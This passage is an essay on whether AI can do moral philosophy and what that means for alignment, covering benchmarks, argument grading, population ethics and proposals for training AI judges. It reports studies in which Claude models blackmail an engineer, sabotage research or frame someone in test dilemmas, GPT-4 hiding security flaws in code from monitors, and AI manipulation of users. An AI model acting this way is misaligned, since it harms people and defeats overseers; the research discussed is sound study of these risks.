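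Much smaller models did almost as well on the rubric-writing task, which makes high scores on it harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, but Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was much larger in free-form answers, where Opus covered 70.9% and Mistral 54.1%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. The test may instead be too easy, because a long list of standard concerns (consent, harm, honesty, the interests of everyone affected) will match most of the points in any other list of this kind.

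On either explanation, the ability to list considerations doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar say that moral reasoning isn't a matter of naming as many considerations as possible, and that organizing them into a reasonable answer is a different ability. A model can list both a promise and the harm of keeping it without being able to determine which matters more.

### Judging other people's arguments

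Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones. They note that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree on how good an argument is. For example, both supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can see that an objection about infinite welfare is irrelevant to someone who applies the theory only to finite cases.

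The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people rated them, with Emery Cooper giving 946 of the 1,458 ratings. The raters scored each critique on several criteria, including how central its target is, how successful the attack is, whether its claims are correct and how clear it is. They also gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1.

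One of the texts tries to derive an "ought" from an "is":

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A critique in the dataset mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. A better critique targets the second premise, which implies that if Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it.

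Three human raters gave the bad critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it for pointing out the hidden "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing the models examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

To rank the models, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same text and checked whether a model put them in the same order as Cooper had. A wrong order counted for more if Cooper's two scores were far apart. Lower numbers are better:

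| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

The ranking roughly follows the models' general ability. But letting a model think before it answered made little difference, slightly improving the result for Claude Opus 4.1 and worsening it for Claude Sonnet 4. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn this kind of thinking mainly from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

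The best of these models were approaching the human raters. On a second measure, which compares the scores themselves, Caspar Oesterheld differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average and GPT-5 by 0.208. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed the gap. A high score could also be misleading, because a model can do well by recognizing styles. The long critiques that the researchers wrote are nearly always strong, while the critiques that models wrote are more often weak.

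The human ratings support the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. In one case, raters disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but still largely agreed about how strong the critique was.

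The six raters disagreed most often about what a text meant, which is also the main difficulty in formalizing an argument. Judging some critiques also required background knowledge. One text compares choosing a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby. A critic replies that choosing the embryo harms nobody, because a different child would otherwise have existed. Many people find this persuasive at first, but the view behind it has well-known objections, and the raters had to decide whether to take them into account. The raters also worked closely together, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have produced different results.

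Agreement is lower when the human judgements come from non-experts. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) asked 12 openly available models to choose the better argument in pairs drawn from 20 debate topics. The best model's agreement with people was 0.493, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one person had judged each pair, so it isn't clear how well people would have agreed with each other.

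### Rewarding a model for arguing well

If models can recognize good arguments, it might seem possible to improve their moral judgement by rewarding them for arguing well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma 4. The training worked as follows:

1. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and encoded each as a situation with two conflicting duties.
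2. A solver checked that someone in the situation could fulfil either duty but not both. This removed false dilemmas, in which an easy compromise would have been available, and left 156.
3. The small model argued each dilemma from five standpoints: Kantian, utilitarian, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. It wrote eight answers for each dilemma and standpoint.
4. The same model compared every pair of answers for the quality of their arguments, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
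5. The training made the model more likely to write the kind of answer that won.

The model was a reasonable judge of human arguments, at least in clear cases. When people strongly preferred one of two arguments, and the model made the same choice whichever argument came first, it agreed with them 93.3% of the time. It did little better than chance when people were almost evenly divided.

Training mostly changed how the model wrote. It used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons with "because" or concessions with "though". These changes appeared under all five standpoints, so the model had not adopted a particular moral theory. Kantian terms became less frequent when it was arguing as a Kantian.

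De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on moral questions it had not seen in training. For comparison, they also gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples in its prompt:

| Test | Before training | After training | Four examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
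| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

After training, the model gave firmer verdicts and changed them less often when the order of the options was swapped. But it was as likely as before to side with whoever described a quarrel, and more likely to accept the user's description of the problem. Suppose a user writes, "My flatmate selfishly insists on silence after eleven. Should I confront him or move out?" A decisive model may recommend one of the two without addressing whether wanting quiet at that hour is selfish.

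The title uses "validity" differently from logicians. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call a judgement valid if it withstands the user's assumptions and matches the accepted moral of a fable. In logical terms, the trained model's fault is closer to unsoundness, since it may reason well enough from a premise it should have checked. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the premise that is easiest to obtain, which is the one in the prompt.

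The harm from training was small. Acceptance of users' framing rose by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.3 when a larger model scored the answers, and accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, ran each version of the training once and did not have people evaluate its arguments. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this reward failed to improve moral judgement than that it made judgement worse. The column for the four examples is stronger evidence for the wider point, because the most consistent model was also by far the most willing to accept the user's framing.

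This is a problem for using consistency as a test of moral competence, because a model can pass by consistently giving wrong answers. The solver couldn't catch such errors, because it checked only that the duties conflicted. It treated every duty as absolute, so it couldn't represent preventing a serious injury as more important than keeping a promise. The model alone resolved the dilemma, acting as its own judge.

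### Pensatura's record of reasons

A more ambitious project aims to let people inspect the grounds of an argument. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros imagined tools that would translate philosophical prose into formal logic, and others that would derive the consequences of thousands of propositions under hundreds of logics. They are now building Pensatura, a system that Clay's *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026) presents as a way to provide "philosophy on demand" for important decisions.

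Pensatura coordinates many AI tasks to look up sources, develop arguments, consider objections and put together an answer. It stores the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. Each stored argument has premises and a separate support claim, which states how the premises support the conclusion. The support claim can have its own grounds and objections.

One of Clay's examples is an AI laboratory that has to decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own safety tests. An argument about this might run:

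- **Premises:** The system passed the tests. The system helped design them.
- **Conclusion:** The laboratory should not yet let the system work unsupervised.
- **Support claim:** Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the test-taker helped design it, and unsupervised work requires strong evidence.

Someone could accept both premises and reject the support claim, perhaps because independent experts had reviewed the tests. Recording the support claim separately shows where the disagreement is. The claim resembles the hidden premises that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to find in arguments about climate engineering, but Pensatura is supposed to record it from the start.

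The system uses Lean to check arguments once they are in formal language. In this example, the support claim would have to become one or more premises, and Lean could then confirm that the conclusion follows from them. Lean couldn't determine how strong the evidence from the tests is. Pensatura's separate methods for assessing probabilities would be more relevant to that question.

Pensatura also stores rival interpretations of a text and distinguishes improved versions of an argument from the original. That distinction would have helped with Lowe's argument for God's existence, whose later formal versions moved steadily away from what he wrote.

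Pensatura has a working prototype, limited so far to philosophical questions about AI research. Clay reports that it processes about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and he expects it to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. These figures measure computing, not the quality of the philosophy. Clay says the prototype is more impressive than he had imagined, but he is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success. Until they do, it will be hard to show that Pensatura's answers are better than those of an ordinary language model, let alone those of a good philosopher. The editor who published his post doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers.

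### What philosophers make of the results

Philosophers' opinions of AI may depend on whether they know they are reading its work. Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years, interviewing them about AI and asking them to rate anonymous answers to philosophical questions. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* that the scholars at first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool. Later they developed a more principled objection, that AI lacks the understanding, bodily experience and responsibility that real philosophy requires. Yet in the blind ratings they credited AI's answers with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

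Meng and colleagues see a failure to update beliefs in light of the evidence. Weinberg mentions the possibility that the philosophers were unfairly changing their criteria, as well as the researchers' suggestion that the study had prompted them to think harder about what philosophy is. The two sets of judgements are compatible, because a text can be original even if whatever produced it understood nothing. For example, Nitpick's countermodels sometimes surprised the philosophers who asked for them, though nobody thinks Nitpick understands metaphysics. The study had only 16 participants, so it can't show how common these attitudes are.

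Another group of philosophers is now judging essays they know to be mainly the work of AI. The *AI Philosophy Competition* accepted entries until 31 October 2026, each with a report on how the entrant had produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Branden Fitelson, who helped introduce PROVER9 to metaphysics. They will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

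## Prospects for the moral questions that alignment depends on

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as people want, including in situations nobody planned for. Some of those situations raise moral questions. An AI adviser has to persuade people without manipulating them, and a system that helps plan the settlement of other planets has to decide how much the welfare of people who don't yet exist should count.

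### How much philosophy alignment needs

Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that alignment depends on philosophy mainly because AI systems will have to apply human concepts to many unfamiliar cases. People learn what "honest" means from everyday examples, and philosophers try to work out how such a concept applies in cases the examples don't cover. Carlsmith wants AI systems to extend our concepts to such cases in ways we would endorse on reflection. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself.

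Carlsmith rejects several stronger claims. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue than accept that people must give an AI exactly the right values because it will end up running the world. He also denies that every concept an AI uses must withstand unlimited optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that even an AI built to make paperclips would drift towards odd borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the optimization pressure that a particular system puts on it. A system that keeps its conduct honest puts less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

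He also denies that we must solve ethics, consciousness and decision theory before building advanced AI, or even know how we would solve them. We don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. People often get moral questions wrong, and most of these mistakes, though sometimes harmful, can be corrected later.

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a question that can't wait. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to leave her job, and the AI can predict that she will stay if it mentions her pension first and leave if it mentions her commute first. Both facts are true and relevant, but whichever comes first will steer her decision. Asking which order she prefers doesn't avoid the problem, because the wording of that question may steer her too. In other cases there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for any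 human to understand. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems came to manipulate people systematically. The risk also arises early, because the systems that help with alignment research will be able to manipulate the researchers.

He expects advanced AI to be capable of the kind of philosophy we would endorse, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it. He calls this philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to cases such as medical experiments on pigs. Different people may also extend them differently, so it is unclear whose philosophy an AI should do.

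If Carlsmith is right, we can leave most of the hard moral questions until we have safe AI systems to help with them. So it matters whether their help would be any good.

### Reasons in training

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the moral reasons in a model's training affect what it does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material:

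| Training material | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and usually explains its ethics | about 3% |
| About three times as much of the same | about 1% |

The AI did the right thing in all the examples, so demonstrating good behaviour achieved much less than demonstrating it with reasons.

Training on examples in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice worked as well as the largest of these sets, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The best results required Claude to rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of its conduct, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the original test.

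The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The researchers produced the better examples by instructing a model to be open about its uncertainty, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the answers probably differed in tone and caution as well as in reasoning. A cleaner test would keep the actions and tone the same and change only the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests can't rule out misbehaviour in situations they didn't include.

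Still, advice about other people's dilemmas changed how the model acted in its own, which is the kind of extension to new cases that Carlsmith describes. If good reasons carry over this way, bad ones may too, so people writing a constitution need a way to tell them apart. They can't use the misbehaviour rate to do this for disputed questions, because although everyone agrees that the AI shouldn't blackmail the engineer, people disagree about what it should say about future generations.

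### Weighing future people

Many people think that making existing people happier is good, but that creating more happy people is neither good nor bad. On this view, a government considering a settlement on Mars should ask how it would affect people alive now and needn't count the lives of the settlers' descendants as a benefit. John Broome has shown that this attractive idea is hard to state consistently. A small version of his argument has two people, Ben, who already exists, and Ada, who may never exist:

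| Outcome | Ben's welfare | Ada's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Never exists |
| B | 50 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 |
| D | 45 | 50 |

Start with three premises:

- **Neutrality:** Adding a person with a good life, without affecting anyone else, leaves an outcome exactly as good as before.
- **Benefit:** If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody, that outcome is better.
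- **Transitivity:** "At least as good as" is transitive, as in Parfit's paradox.

Neutrality implies that B and C are each exactly as good as A, so Transitivity implies that they are exactly as good as each other. But Benefit implies that C is better than B, so the premises contradict each other.

A model finder can confirm that Neutrality, Benefit and Transitivity are all needed. Without Neutrality, C can be best and A worst. Without Benefit, all three outcomes can be equally good. Without Transitivity, A can be exactly as good as both B and C even though C is better than B.

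The most natural repair is to weaken Neutrality, so that adding Ada makes an outcome neither better nor worse, but not necessarily equally good. The three premises are then consistent, because A can be incomparable with both B and C. This repair has a surprising consequence, which appears when we add outcome D and one more premise:

- **Trade-off:** D is better than B, since Ada gains 30 and Ben loses only 5.

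1. Suppose that A is at least as good as D. D is better than B, so A is better than B. That contradicts the weaker Neutrality.
2. Suppose instead that D is at least as good as A. C is better than D by Benefit, so C is better than A. That contradicts the weaker Neutrality too.
3. So A and D are incomparable.

Ben is a tenth worse off in D than in A, and the only thing that could offset his loss is Ada's existence, which was supposed to count for nothing. Yet D is not worse than A. If the government asked an AI adviser whether people alive now should give up a tenth of their welfare to settle Mars, an adviser that accepted these premises would have to answer that neither choice is better.

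A proof assistant could check all of this in moments, and anyone who held the original view would learn something from it. But they could respond in different ways. Mira might accept the conclusion and say that governments are free to choose in such cases, or she might decide that Ada's life counts as a benefit after all, which would take her closer to total utilitarianism and the repugnant conclusion.

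Tom might reject Trade-off because he thinks that whether one outcome is better than another depends on what the other options are. He agrees that D is better than B if Ada will exist anyway. But if A is also available, he thinks that Ben has a complaint about D, because his sacrifice was avoidable, and that Ada would have no complaint if she never existed.

The proof treats "better" as a relation between two outcomes, so it can't express Tom's view. A fairer formalization would add the set of available options as a third term in the relation. The proof would then need Trade-off to hold even when A is an option, which Tom denies. A program can check the consequences of Tom's view as easily as those of Mira's, but it can't determine whose advice the government should follow.

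### Searching for reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers commonly deal with such conflicts by looking for a reflective equilibrium. As Carlsmith describes it, they go back and forth between judgements about cases and general principles, revising each in the light of the other. A judgement about a case has some weight, but a strong enough principle can override it, and simplicity counts too. Philosophers hope to make everything fit together, though they may still prefer different ways of doing so.

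Software can search for such a fit if someone supplies numbers. Suppose Mira and Tom each rate, from 0 to 10, how reluctant they would be to give up the three original premises:

| Premise | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 4 | 8 |
| Benefit | 9 | 9 |
| Transitivity | 8 | 5 |

A solver looks for the consistent set that each person can reach by giving up the least. In its solutions, Mira gives up Neutrality and Tom gives up Transitivity. Geist and Endriss's search shows that a computer can handle 20 premises, so the size of the search is not the main obstacle.

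The numbers are a bigger problem, because they determine the result and the program can't supply them. People also change them as they reason. For example, Tom may care less about Neutrality once he sees what it implies about Ben. And the solver can only choose among the premises it is given, so it could not have returned a weaker version of Neutrality unless somebody had put that version on the list.

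Even one person's starting points may conflict. *Where Intuitions Conflict* (Weinberg 2026) presents Joshua Knobe's argument that a philosophical question often gives the same person opposing intuitions. If so, a single rating of 8 may hide strong intuitions on both sides. Knobe thinks that in some cases both intuitions could be right, for example if an act breaks the law in one sense but not in a deeper sense. A formalizer could represent the two senses with separate symbols. In other cases the intuitions can't both be true, and the person has to choose between them.

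A more useful program would show Tom the consequences of his ratings and let him revise them, repeating this until he was satisfied. Carlsmith suggests another experiment, in which AI systems reflect on their own moral views under safe conditions and researchers observe which views they reach. This would be a good way to discover how a system's values might change, but it wouldn't show that people would endorse the result.

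### Formalizing the whole literature

Strohmaier's proposal to formalize published theories in bulk would extend this kind of work to all of philosophy. He thinks the most promising areas are decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, where results are easiest to check. In areas without determinate answers, he expects AI to establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium". AI agents would consider thousands of possible moves in a debate and try different ways of combining philosophers' published judgements. Because there is always another counterexample to look for, he predicts that results will improve with spending on computing and that philosophy will become capital-intensive.

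Sceptics point out that AI-written philosophy tends to dwell on minor technical points. Strohmaier largely agrees, but replies that AI systems have discovered new algorithms, which shows they are inventive enough for a search like this. The reply is convincing for this purpose, since the premise about slight steps in Arrhenius's theorems could easily have been mistaken for a minor technical point.

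The objection that a coherent theory can still be false is harder to answer. Someone who believes that only people born on a Tuesday matter can have a consistent ethics. An equilibrium also has to fit judgements about cases, which would rule out the Tuesday theory for nearly everyone. But this requirement wouldn't rule out Mira's view or Tom's, because each fits the judgements of the person who holds it. The published literature doesn't provide a neutral standard either, because it overrepresents the judgements of professional philosophers.

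Strohmaier's search could make mistaken views harder to hold. If agents worked out the consequences of Tom's view for thousands of choices, he might find that it recommends something he can't accept. If he found nothing like that, his opponents would have to take his view more seriously.

### Philosophers who grade AIs that grade AIs

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI could do more than map the options. The blogger puts the chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, describes an "escalating ladder" that might achieve this:

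1. Philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the answers.
2. Developers use the grades to train systems that reason somewhat better than the philosophers do.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.
4. Developers build several such series of systems and place most trust in the conclusions on which they converge.

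The plan assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. A reader who commented on the post at Forethought asks why we should think this is true in general. It is certainly easier to see that Parfit was a good philosopher than to write *Reasons and Persons*, but he is a favorable example because readers knew who he was and had decades to discuss his arguments. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) points out that expert authorship and publication in a good journal are each evidence that a view is worth thinking about. A philosopher who grades an unknown AI system's answer lacks that evidence.

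The graders' standards may also change, as the philosophers' apparently did in the three-year study that Weinberg reported. Any bias in the first grades can also pass up the ladder. If the philosophers slightly prefer answers that sound confident, the first AI graders learn this preference and teach it to their successors. In the self-reward study, a small model trained on its own grades became more decisive without becoming a better judge. At each step of the ladder, the people who might notice such a change would understand less of the work.

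Bentham's Bulldog hopes that convergence would reveal whether the systems were finding the truth. This works only if the systems are reasonably independent. Systems that learned from the same books and graders might agree because they share a mistake. Agreement would be more convincing if developers started one ladder with Kantian graders and another with utilitarian graders, and both reached the same view about Ada and Ben.

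Moral views might never converge, even among skilled reasoners. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case more skill would only produce more sophisticated versions of both. The blogger replies that humans know things that neither observation nor consistency can establish, such as that the universe didn't come into existence five minutes ago with false memories already in our heads. Evolution didn't select us for knowing this, the blogger argues, so our general intelligence must have been enough to know it, and an AI's might be too.

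A commenter objects that such knowledge comes from evidence. We believe that stars continue to exist once they are too far away to see because well-tested physics implies it. This answer works for stars, but it can't rule out that the universe began five minutes ago, because every observation would be the same either way. So the blogger is right that reasoning can do more than make beliefs consistent. But almost nobody doubts that the universe is old, whereas careful philosophers have disagreed for decades about future people, so the example gives little reason to expect better reasoning to end their disagreement.

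### Trusting rules that work elsewhere

Training needs some signal of success, and Carlsmith thinks this may be uniquely hard to get in philosophy, especially ethics. Someone training an AI to make long-range forecasts can at least check its short-range ones. Ethics never provides such feedback. We can see what philosophers come to agree on, but they may agree on something false.

Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, proposed a way round this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He would find out which rules of reasoning work best on questions whose answers we can check, then apply them to questions whose answers we can't. Two such rules are to ask whether you would draw the same conclusion if it favoured the other political side, and to announce your hypothesis before you see the data. Some journals now accept studies on the basis of their plans, before anyone knows the results. According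 to Shulman, the findings of these studies replicate about as often as they should, while only about half of the findings in prestigious journals replicate.

Developers can already train an AI to follow rules written in ordinary language. They could compare many sets of rules and keep one that was short and simple, so that nobody could build the desired answers into it. A harder test would be to give an AI only the evidence available in 1900 and see whether the rules led it towards quantum mechanics. Shulman admits that history provides few independent tests. For example, an AI that has been corrected on quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

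Bentham's Bulldog calls this "the Carl plan" and considers it perhaps the most promising, but notes that good reasoning about facts may not be enough in ethics. When a general principle conflicts with a firm judgement about a case, one rule is to give up the principle. Another is to keep the principle if it is simple and explains a great deal, and to distrust the judgement. In physics, experiments can show which rule works better in which circumstances. Applied to future people, the first rule might lead an AI to reject total utilitarianism because of the repugnant conclusion, while the second might lead it to accept both. A good record in physics doesn't show that moral judgements should count for as much, or as little, as measurements do.

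The blogger replies that if this plan fails, it is hard to see what else could assure us that an AI has the right answers. A commenter at Forethought answers that we can also ask whether the rules are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog partly agrees and suggests also testing the AI on moral and philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer. That would help with slavery or torture, but somebody has to decide which questions belong in the test. For example, total utilitarians would fail if the answer key included the claim that the repugnant conclusion is false, but might pass if it didn't.

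Shulman's examples show that the plan is likely to work best on moral positions that rest on bad factual claims or bad logic. Kings once claimed that God had appointed them, and opponents of women's rights argued that women must be barred from certain professions because women didn't want to enter them. Better reasoning could remove similar mistakes from the debate about Mars, such as false beliefs about how well the settlers would live or how much a settlement would protect humanity from extinction. But Mira and Tom could agree about all of that and still disagree about Ada.

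### Errors that persuade

All these proposals would produce many arguments, including some bad ones that look good. Weinberg's *New* (2026), a notice about a series of books on the philosophy of AI, quotes the series editor, Seth Lazar, as saying that AI can now write a "superficially-plausible philosophy paper" from a single prompt. Mathematicians face a similar danger from what De Toffoli calls "simil-proofs", apparent proofs that contain no obvious errors but may later turn out to be wrong (discussed in Weatherall and Wolfson 2026). Lean can expose a simil-proof by rejecting the faulty step, but it can't reject a false moral premise. Training a model to convince philosophers would reward the errors that philosophers fail to notice.

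Shulman suggests looking for such errors on purpose. Researchers would train an AI to deceive a weaker judge while obeying the rules of good reasoning. If the AI kept failing, the rules would deserve more trust. He mentions an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide security flaws in computer code and researchers tried various ways of catching it, with some success.

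The researchers running such a test need to know the truth, even though the judge doesn't, because otherwise they can't tell whether a deception has succeeded. For moral arguments, they could plant the errors themselves. For example, they could take a valid argument about future people, change the meaning of "better" halfway through, and reward an AI for getting the altered version past a panel of philosophers. This would be a useful measure of how well people detect shifts in meaning, but it wouldn't measure how well they detect a false principle that everyone on the panel already believes.

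### Answers without understanding

Even if one of these plans worked and an AI gave the right answer about future people, some philosophers think this would leave out much of what they want from philosophy. Mathematicians are already having a similar argument. After an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. They say a proof is special because people can, in principle, go through it themselves, which gives them a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. But a computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands.

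In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) also holds that mathematicians ultimately want understanding, not only true statements. Steven Strogatz has predicted that computers will become like oracles, producing correct mathematics that people can't follow. On Science Friday, the mathematician Emily Riehl agreed that an oracle that only sorted theorems into true and false would leave mathematicians unsatisfied.

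Weinberg doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers, and worries about what systems like Pensatura might replace. Lazar's book series likewise treats philosophical progress as more than the accumulation of true claims. Morality poses a special difficulty because many philosophers think people shouldn't adopt moral views simply on the word of others, even experts. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes a long tradition of such scepticism. Most of us would believe a chemist about the boiling point of ethanol, but it would be strange to give up meat solely because of a reliable machine's verdict, without understanding why eating it would be wrong.

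One reply is that some decisions can't wait for everyone to understand them. If the AI laboratory in Clay's example has to decide this week how far to trust its research system, a well-supported answer is better than a hasty one. But the laboratory's staff and the public could reasonably ask for the reasons for the decision, and being told that the system recommended it would not satisfy them.

An essay in Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, offers a more general reply. Its author once feared that AI would deprive people of discovery, but now thinks a discovery matters for what it brings, not for who makes it first. Penicillin would have saved as many lives if a machine had found it. This answers people who regret losing the chance to be first, but not De Toffoli and Duede, because the author counts understanding among the things a discovery can bring.

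Their complaint applies less to formal arguments in ethics than to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In mathematics, hardly anyone disputes the axioms, and most of the insight is in the proof. In the argument about Ada and Ben, the proof takes three lines and everything interesting is in the premises. Someone who relied on Lean for those three lines would still have to decide for themselves whether to accept Neutrality and Trade-off. This advantage depends on the argument being short. If Strohmaier's agents derived a conclusion from four thousand premises from across moral philosophy, a government minister would have to take most of the premises on trust, as well as the proof.
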